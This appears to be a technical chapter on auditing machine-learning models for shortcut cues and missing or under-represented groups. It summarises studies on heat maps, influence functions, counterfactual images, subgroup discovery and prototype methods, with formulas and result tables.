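The second step is to change the cue and leave the rest of the input alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for this purpose. Let $j$ be the class that the cue $c$ goes with and $f(x)$ the class that the model predicts for an input $x$ without the cue. The score is the share of inputs that move to class $j$ when someone adds the cue:

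$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If a developer pastes the tag onto 200 untagged X-rays that the model classifies as healthy, and the model then classifies 180 of them as sick, the score is 0.9. Pasting a blank patch of the same size onto the same X-rays is a useful control, because covering part of an image can change a prediction whatever the patch contains.

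The reverse test is to remove the cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran both tests on a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag barely affected the prediction of a deep neural network with similarly high test accuracy.

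A developer cannot paste some cues, such as a patient's age or the scanner model, onto an image. For these cues, the developer can take real cases that have the cue but not the label $j$, and check whether the model predicts $j$ for them more often than for similar cases without the cue. This is weaker evidence than a pasting test, because cases that share one property often share others.

Explanations can support these tests if the developer picks the right inputs. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heat maps for inputs that contain the cue, and for the class associated with the cue. A search for influential training examples should likewise start from a case that contains the cue.

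### How heat maps are computed

The simplest feature attribution uses the gradient. If $F(x)$ is the model's score for a class, the importance of pixel $i$ is $|\partial F / \partial x_i|$, or how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image; Adebayo and colleagues used 50 in their experiments.

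A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can differ from what produced the score. Suppose the score for "sick" depends only on the brightness $t$ of a tag, between 0 and 1, and equals $\min(1, 2t)$. For a fully bright tag the gradient is zero, because dimming the tag slightly would leave the score at 1, although the tag is the only reason for the prediction. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline image $\bar x$, usually all black, to the real one:

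$$(x_i - \bar x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the bright tag, this gives 1, the whole score. But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero, so with a black baseline the map cannot highlight a black mark, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

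$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If a unit with a relevance of 0.9 received a contribution of 1 from the lungs and 2 from the tag, it passes 0.3 back to the lungs and 0.6 to the tag. The pixels' scores add up to the model's output. Guided backpropagation also alters the backward pass, by discarding negative signals at each unit. Earlier studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues found that methods of this type can ignore the parameters in a network's higher layers, so a sharp map may be inaccurate.

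Perturbation methods hide part of the input and run the model again. Hiding the bright tag lowers the score from 1 to 0. LIME, a well-known variant, fits a linear model to the original model's predictions on many altered copies of one input. These methods work without access to the model's internals, but they require many runs, and an image with part of it hidden may be unlike anything in the training data.

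### Grouping heat maps by strategy

A developer with no particular cue in mind can use Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method by Lapuschkin and colleagues that groups similar heat maps. Looking through the maps one by one is slow, and a rare pattern is easy to miss. SpRAy uses relevance propagation to compute a heat map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and measures how similar each pair is. Spectral clustering then splits the maps where the similarity between them is weakest. It also produces eigenvalues, and a large gap between two successive ones indicates well-separated groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

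SpRAy found four strategies in the horse classifier. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. The tag produced two groups because its position differed, which suggests SpRAy would struggle with a cue that could appear anywhere.

SpRAy also exposed a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each photograph square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to larger datasets by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering as a two-dimensional map where a person can look for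 groups.

### Images that would change the decision

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an input that leads the model to a different decision. Comparing it with the original can reveal a cue the developer had not thought of. For example, the networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on COVID-19 X-rays added or removed left–right markers. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for modifying chest X-rays, notes that earlier generators sometimes invented details and that radiologists had not evaluated their images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) derives the changes from the classifier alone, but its developers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing.

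A generator trained on the same data may add a tag because sick patients' X-rays tend to have one, even if the classifier ignores the tag. The developer should treat each change as a candidate shortcut and test it separately by pasting it in or cutting it out.

Real images avoid invented details. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sort the pictures in each class by how strongly they show spurious cues. They start from a network whose internal features are relatively easy to interpret, and select the five features that add most to the score for each class. A person looks at the pictures that activate each feature most and decides whether it belongs to the class. If $S$ is the set of features judged spurious, $r_i(x)$ the activation of feature $i$ by picture $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ its mean and standard deviation within the class, then

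$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The lowest-ranked pictures serve as natural counterfactuals. Otters, for example, appear in water at the top of the ranking and on land at the bottom. People judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs in ImageNet to be spurious, across 357 of the 1,000 classes. All 89 models tested did worse on low-ranked pictures than on high-ranked ones. In a hair-colour benchmark designed around a gender cue, the ranking also revealed a link between skin colour and hair colour that Wang and colleagues believe nobody had reported before. But the method can only rank by cues that the chosen network has learned and that a person can recognise.

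### Training examples that share an artifact

Heat maps poorly capture cues that depend on how parts of the input relate to each other. In one language task, a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. A heat map that highlights single words does not show that the model is comparing them.

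Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked for this shortcut in the training examples that most influenced each prediction. They trained BERT, a language model, on 10,000 sentence pairs. One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. The most influential training pairs were not about managers or secretaries, but in every pair shown in the paper, the two sentences shared many words. The model may therefore have relied on shared words rather than grammar.

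The influence scores were tested by removing the 10% of training examples that most supported each prediction and retraining the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. For film reviews, the average drop was 6.0% after removing the most supportive examples and 1.7% after removing random ones.

They then measured how strongly each prediction was tied to word overlap. If the model uses the shortcut, pairs with high overlap should have large positive or negative influence scores, so a plot of overlap against influence should be U-shaped. They fitted a quadratic curve to the plot and used its squared-term coefficient as the measure. It averaged about 0.0033 on test pairs designed to have complete overlap and 0.00065 on ordinary pairs. On the designed pairs it was nearly the same for "yes" and "no" predictions, so overlap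 seems to have affected the model even when it predicted "no". When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003, which suggests that negation partly displaced overlap as a cue.

Han and colleagues warn that a shared artifact among influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shortcut. The examples may also share something else, and someone has to notice or guess the artifact before measuring it.

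### A test with planted cues

Most of these successes come from researchers who already suspected the cue. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help people who don't suspect the cue. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task they planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

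They compared heat maps using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. From this index they built three measures of reliability:

- The known-cue measure compares the defective model's map for an image with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. It should be high.
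- The cause-for-concern measure compares the defective and sound models' maps for images without the cue. If it is high, a reviewer who sees only such images gets no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for images with the cue. If it is high, a sound model can look defective.

The table gives the results for bone age. The first figure in each pair of columns is the range for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

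| Measure | Tag: three gradient methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three gradient methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but missed the blur, even though the models relied on both. Results for stripes were similar to those for the tag. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag, but it also produced the most similar maps for sound and defective models. On tagged images, even the sound models' maps resembled the ideal map of the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61.

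The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. For three of the methods, the two models' maps differed considerably even on images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the maps would not reveal an unknown cue. This is plausible because a reviewer who sees an unusual map of an untagged hand has no reason to connect it with hospital tags. Two sound models might also produce different maps.

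They also tested two other types of explanation, TCAV and influential training examples. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. When someone tested for each cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Scores for other concepts did not reveal a hidden cue. When the model was defective, the influential training examples included more images with the cue, but only if the test case had the cue too. These examples also came more often from the correct class, which could make a defective model look more trustworthy.

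In the accompanying study, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. Some were told that the model might rely on spurious cues, and the rest were told nothing about them. Each person saw either one type of explanation or only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

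| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Defective model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had no warning did not conclusively reject the defective models with any of the methods. All three types of explanation lowered the median rating of these models from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and influential examples lowered the rating of sound models just as much. Among people who had a warning, only those using TCAV rejected the defective models. The participants were not doctors judging X-rays, so the study is weak evidence of how specialists would do.

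### Information that people do not see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues published the main reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argued that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while ideal maps scored 1.000. They proposed training a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a defective model or a sound one. The classifier's accuracy is the divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

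The planted cues were a small square, a stripe and faint noise across the whole image. For each cue, the experiment used 100 defective and 100 sound models trained on simple computer-drawn shapes. The classifier was trained on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested on those of the other 30 of each kind.

| Explanation | First set of shapes | Second set of shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
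| Influential examples (TracIn) | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the second set, the classifier recognised defective models almost perfectly from heat maps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the affected class. People could see nothing unusual in these maps. Explanations can therefore contain traces of an unknown shortcut that Adebayo and colleagues' participants could not have used. But the classifier had learned from 70 defective models with exactly the same cue, and a developer who suspects a single model and doesn't know the cue has no such training set. The experiment also used simple images, so it doesn't show that anyone can yet detect shortcuts this way in a hospital's X-rays.

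### Heat maps follow what stands out

A later experiment gives a likely reason for the false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In a second version, the watermark appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it gave no information about which animal was shown. The third version had no watermarks.

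The networks trained on the first version learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test pictures. A heat map that reflects what a model has learned should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first group of networks.

The five heat-map methods tested, including integrated gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, barely distinguished between watermarks that had been informative in training and those that had not. In all three groups of networks, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether it had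 been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without one. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Reversing the colour code so that higher numbers meant darker pixels left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged, but two of the methods now gave watermarked areas less importance instead of more. This fits the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies a pixel's score by its distance from the baseline, although integrated gradients changed less consistently.

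Clark and colleagues argue that the horse example needs re-examination, because a heat map might have highlighted the source tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. The classifier did rely on the tag, since cutting and pasting it changed the predictions. Heat maps also depend at least partly on the model, since the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider on pictures with the same tag. Clark and colleagues used only one network design with default settings, and they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class. Despite these limits, a bright watermark on a heat map is weak evidence of a shortcut. A model may also use an uninformative watermark harmlessly, to correct for the watermark's effect on the pixels underneath.

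Comparing several models' maps for the same images could reduce the effect of features that simply stand out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the audited model with one trained on balanced data and another trained to recognise a sensitive attribute, such as sex. It ranks the regions of each image by their importance to each model, then tests whether the audited model's ranking resembles that of the model trained to recognise the attribute. This can locate cues that people cannot see, such as signs of sex in chest X-rays or brain scans, but only if the attribute is recorded.

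### Proposing cues automatically

For text, a language model can propose the candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give one batches of training examples without labels and ask for surface patterns that should not matter to the task. The language model writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". The method then works in three steps:

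1. It runs each program on the training data and keeps the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
2. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut.

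On the two-sentence task, the first step left ten patterns, including the known cues of word overlap and negation. The rewriting test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining, relied on six. In the data, the odds of one label were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model relied on this pattern. Correlations in the data therefore do not reliably show what a particular model has learned.

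As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where words of praise are legitimate evidence of sentiment. It found strong correlations but confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test as shortcuts. This suggests that the method avoids false alarms, but the rewritten reviews had to keep the same sentiment, so other words of praise or criticism could have replaced those removed.

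The method also found useful groups in online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of its ten patterns involved mentions of identities, such as religions, and together they covered six of the eight identities people had annotated in the dataset. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the confirmed patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

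The rewriting test has its own errors. Of 100 rewritten examples checked, 94 kept the right answer. When several patterns occur together, the method removes them together, so it can overstate the effect of each. It also cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style that no simple program can express.

A similar approach works for sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts in temporal explanations* (2026) describes a method that looks for and names sounds that recur in explanations of a classifier's predictions. In tests with five planted cues, the classifiers learned four as shortcuts. The method named three of these precisely, described the fourth (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms.

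### Finding the exceptions instead of the cue

Another approach looks for the cases that a shortcut gets wrong, without identifying the shortcut. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from the idea that a fully trained network classifies typical examples by a shared rule and memorises the exceptions, so memorised predictions should be more fragile. Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. This needs two predictions per image and no group labels.

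The test used the bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land.

| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flagged 462 images, of which 169 (36.6%) were exceptions. Those 169 were 70.4% of all the exceptions, which make up only 5% of the data. A reviewer could check what the flagged images have in common. Kumar instead used the flags to define groups and retrained the network with equal weight on each. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Other repairs are possible besides rebalancing, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several.

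This result comes from one dataset and one training run, and memorisation may not be the whole explanation. A strong blur removes a bird's details but keeps the colour of the water or land behind it, so the network may have relied on the background, which gives the wrong answer only for the exceptions. In a medical image where the shortcut was a small tag and the real sign of disease was a large shadow, the same blur might erase the tag and leave the shadow. A developer should try several kinds of perturbation before concluding that a dataset has no exceptions.

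### Which cues can be found

A visible cue is easier to find, but only if it can be separated from the rest of the image. Adebayo and colleagues tried an automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the planted tag in only a quarter of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur. To find invisible cues, the developer needs records of how each image was made, such as the scanner, hospital and date, and can then test whether predictions depend on these details.

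The cue must also appear in the cases that someone inspects. If a tag appears on 2% of images and a reviewer looks at 20 random heat maps, there is a 67% chance that none contains the tag. The reviewer would need 149 images for a 95% chance of seeing it. Methods that process the whole dataset, such as SpRAy, avoid this problem.

Some cues are hard to find because they always occur with the same label, as in the COVID-19 collections that took positive and negative X-rays from different sources. Ranking the images or looking for fragile predictions cannot find a counterexample in such data, because none exists.

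| What the developer knows | Cue people can see | Cue people cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The suspected cue | Add it, remove it and measure the change in predictions | Compare groups using records; compare heat maps with those of a model trained to recognise the cue |
| No suspect, but the data contain exceptions | Group heat maps, rank images, compare influential examples, or have a language model propose patterns | Flag fragile predictions and compare the records of the flagged cases |
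| No suspect and no exceptions | Generate counterfactual images and test each change | Test on data from another source |

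## Finding missing and under-represented groups

A dataset can have correct labels and no misleading cues but still contain too few people from some group for a model to learn about them. Koh and Liang created this defect on purpose in the training data for a logistic regression model that predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data had 127 features for each of about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, and half of the patients had returned. Only 24 patients were children under ten, and 3 of these had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model trained on the remaining patients made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set.

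They picked one of these test children at random and computed how much each training patient had influenced the prediction. The four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and the fourth pushed it towards the right one. In a related calculation, they found that the feature marking a patient as a child contributed substantially to these scores.

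### Why the coefficients looked normal

Koh and Liang also tried the more common check, which is to read the model's coefficients, the fixed weights it gives to each feature. The coefficient for being a child did not look unusual, because fourteen other features had larger ones.

A coefficient measures how far a feature shifts the prediction, regardless of how many patients have that feature. In a simplified example, the model's only feature is whether the patient is a child, and half of the adults return. If 3 of 4 children return, the coefficient is $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$, the same as if 3,000 of 4,000 children return.

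Each training patient has more influence on predictions for their group when the group is smaller. If $m$ of the $n$ training patients are children, and the model gives each child a probability $p$ of returning, the influence formula divides by a curvature of $m\,p(1-p)/n$. For the same $n$ and $p$, each child in a group of 4 therefore has 1,000 times as much influence on predictions for children as each child in a group of 4,000.

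The coefficient's standard error, $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$, would also have been a warning sign. It is 1.15 for 4 children and 0.04 for 4,000. With 4 children, the 95% confidence interval around the predicted 75% runs from 24% to 97%. Even this wide interval excludes the original rate of 12.5%, because the standard error accounts for the small number of children but not for bias in how they were chosen.

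The experiment was an easy case because the hospitals had recorded age, so a simple count would have found the four children. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) repeated the test with models built from decision trees, after removing some of the patients in their forties who had returned. It reports that influence scores helped to detect the mismatch there too, but it compared average scores between groups defined by age and label, so someone first had to think of grouping patients by age.

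### How an average hides a small group

If a group makes up 2% of cases and the model is wrong for 30% of them, but for only 5% of everyone else, the overall error rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.055$$

Reducing the group's error rate to 5% would improve the overall figure by only half a percentage point. With a test set of 1,000 cases, that figure is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so a developer could not detect the improvement.

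The same test set contains about 20 members of the group. If the model is wrong for 6 of them, the measured error rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Measuring the rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 members. A random test set would need 16,000 cases to include that many, so collecting members of the group deliberately is cheaper. This requires knowing who belongs to the group, as in the outside tests of face recognition by sex and race.

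### Groups that nobody has named

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied groups that the labels do not distinguish. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and carry different risks. A dataset has hidden stratification when it contains unrecognised subsets like these, which can affect model performance and patient outcomes. The researchers tried three ways of finding these subsets.

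The first method was to have a radiologist define the subsets and label them in the test data. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in one uncommon location. This method finds only subsets that the radiologist thinks of.

In the second method, a radiologist looked through the model's errors. In the NIH chest X-rays, many of the collapsed lungs that the model missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains appeared in 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung, so the untreated patients, who were in the most danger, were the smaller group. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

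The third approach used an algorithm to search for subsets. The researchers used k-means to group the network's representations of all test images in one class, assigning each image to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres. They tried two to five clusters and compared the high-error clusters with the low-error ones. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known subsets.

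A model can also do poorly on a common group, as it did with those bone and joint X-rays. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal images, but the model's AUC for it was only 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. The original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so wrong labels are a more likely cause than too few examples.

### Clustering cases by what influenced them

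Two cases can look alike to a network but fail for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group test cases by the training examples that influenced them. Their method, InfEmbed, could compare the full list of influence scores for each case, but that list is as long as the training set. It instead compresses each case into a short vector called an influence embedding:

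1. It approximates the inverse Hessian as $H^{-1} \approx M\Lambda^{-1}M^\top$. The columns of $M$ are a small number of directions, 100 in most of the experiments, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the curvature along each.
2. It computes the embedding of each case from its gradient, $\mu(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2}M^\top \nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z)$. The product $\mu(z_i)\cdot\mu(z_{\text{test}})$ is then the approximate influence of a training example on a test case, with positive values for helpful examples.
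3. It groups the test cases by applying k-means to their embeddings.
4. The developer measures accuracy in each group and picks out the worst ones.
5. For each of these, the method adds up the members' embeddings to get a vector $v$, and lists the training examples with the most negative $v\cdot\mu(z_i)$. These examples did the most harm to the group as a whole.

Wang and colleagues proved that cases with similar embeddings also have similar lists of influence scores. If the method uses only the network's last layer, the similarity of two cases before the curvature adjustment is

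$$\big[(y-\hat p)\cdot(y'-\hat p')\big]\,\big[f\cdot f'\big]$$

where $f$ is a case's representation, $\hat p$ its predicted probabilities, and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For example, let the model give two pneumonia patients a 90% chance of being healthy. The first bracket is then 1.62. If one of them is instead a healthy patient to whom the model gives a 90% chance of pneumonia, it is −1.62. Missed cases and false alarms therefore tend to fall into different groups even if the scans look alike.

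Developers who don't know how many groups to ask for can use a variant of the method that keeps splitting the data until it finds groups that meet set criteria, such as at least 25 cases and at most 40% accuracy.

In one benchmark, researchers made some kinds of examples in a class rare before training the models. They scored each method by the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belonged to the affected group. InfEmbed scored 0.65 on everyday images, 0.57 on medical images and 0.64 on medical time series. Domino, a leading method that uses image features from a separate model, scored 0.40, 0.39 and 0.60. In a second benchmark with simple drawings, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and the next best method found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% for the other method.

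In 5,000 ImageNet pictures without planted defects, the method found 25 failing groups with a total of 954 pictures. The network classified only 34.9% of these pictures correctly. One group combined vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training examples for this group all showed clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes. In a set of news stories, the method found a group of 139, mostly labelled "science and technology" but classified as "business". Many were about the earnings or products of technology companies, so the labels were doubtful.

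Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the developer still has to work out what the harmful examples have in common. The test data must also contain the kind of error the developer wants to find.

### Tests of automatic search since 2025

Tests on medical images suggest that automatic search can find failures that recorded patient attributes don't reveal. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a simplified version of Domino to about 22,000 chest X-rays and 68,000 pictures of skin lesions, dividing each set into 15 groups. For the X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Splitting the patients by sex, age or other recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low, and the discovered groups matched these attributes poorly.

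The most extreme result was a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the model's accuracy was only 5%, so it must have called nearly all the harmless lesions malignant. The search grouped cases partly by the model's predictions, so it may simply have collected false alarms. A developer would have to find something else that these lesions share before concluding that the model fails on a particular kind of patient or lesion.

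Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) made the most recent direct comparison in *CB-SLICE*. They tested six methods on datasets with known failing groups, such as landbirds over water. They took the discovered group that best matched each known group and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the known one. The CB-SLICE method works only with models that first predict properties people have named, such as a bird's size, and then use them to predict the label. The other methods' figures are for ordinary networks. They did not test InfEmbed.

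| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Faces | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Plain k-means did badly, so the simple clustering that worked on chest drains may not work as well on other data. Even Domino's groups were often mixed. On the birds, only 5% of all the pictures in the groups that best matched the known failing groups belonged to those failing groups.

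CB-SLICE also gives a specific sign of under-representation. If the model predicts every relevant property correctly but still gets the label wrong, the training data probably contain too few examples with that combination of properties. In the face data, where the task was to tell men from women, one such group was blond men without large noses. Only about 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with about 22% of the women. This check works only if someone has labelled the properties that define the group.

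A search through many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. If a developer checks 100 groups of 20 cases, and the true error rate is 5% in all of them, there is an 80% chance that at least one has a measured error rate of 20% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, therefore treats the groups a search tool returns as candidates, even one with a 95% error rate. A simple safeguard is to search for groups in one part of the data and measure their error rates in another, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

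People can also misread a genuine group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model failed on, and the researchers tested each description on other photographs that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for the object in general.

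| How the photographs were chosen | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. For instance, a search might return ten failures on snowy roads even if the model handles most snowy roads well. Only a quarter of the sets received equivalent descriptions from all three students who saw them.

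### Prototypes, criticisms and distance

A developer can also look for thinly covered groups without using the model's errors. Prototypes are real examples that represent a dataset well, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed a method called MMD-critic for choosing both. It starts from a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two examples are, and picks the set of prototypes $S$ that maximises

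$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many examples, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The method adds one prototype at a time, always the one that raises $J$ most. It then scores how badly the prototypes represent the data around each example:

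$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

A large positive value means examples like $x$ are more common in the data than among the prototypes, and a large negative value means they are less common. The criticisms are examples with large values of either sign, chosen to differ from one another.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 scans come from children, and similarity is 1 within an age group and 0 between age groups. If all the prototypes are adult scans, each child's scan has $w = 0.02$. With only two children's scans, $w$ would be 0.002, and small irregularities among the adult scans could easily produce larger values. The method is therefore better at revealing a small group than a nearly absent one.

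In a pilot study, people assigned animal pictures to the right breed or species 87.5% of the time when they had prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with random examples. The study is weak evidence because it had only four participants, a small number that Jitkrittum (2017) notes in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*. It also did not test whether anyone could find a data defect.

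To identify individual cases that the training data may represent poorly, the developer measures how far a new case's representation lies from those of its nearest training examples, and compares this with the distances for held-out cases from the training hospital. If a distance threshold flags 5% of those held-out cases but 40% of young patients, the training data probably contain few patients like them. Using a fairly large number of neighbours helps, because a test child in the readmission data could have four close neighbours, and only the distant fifth would show how few children there were.

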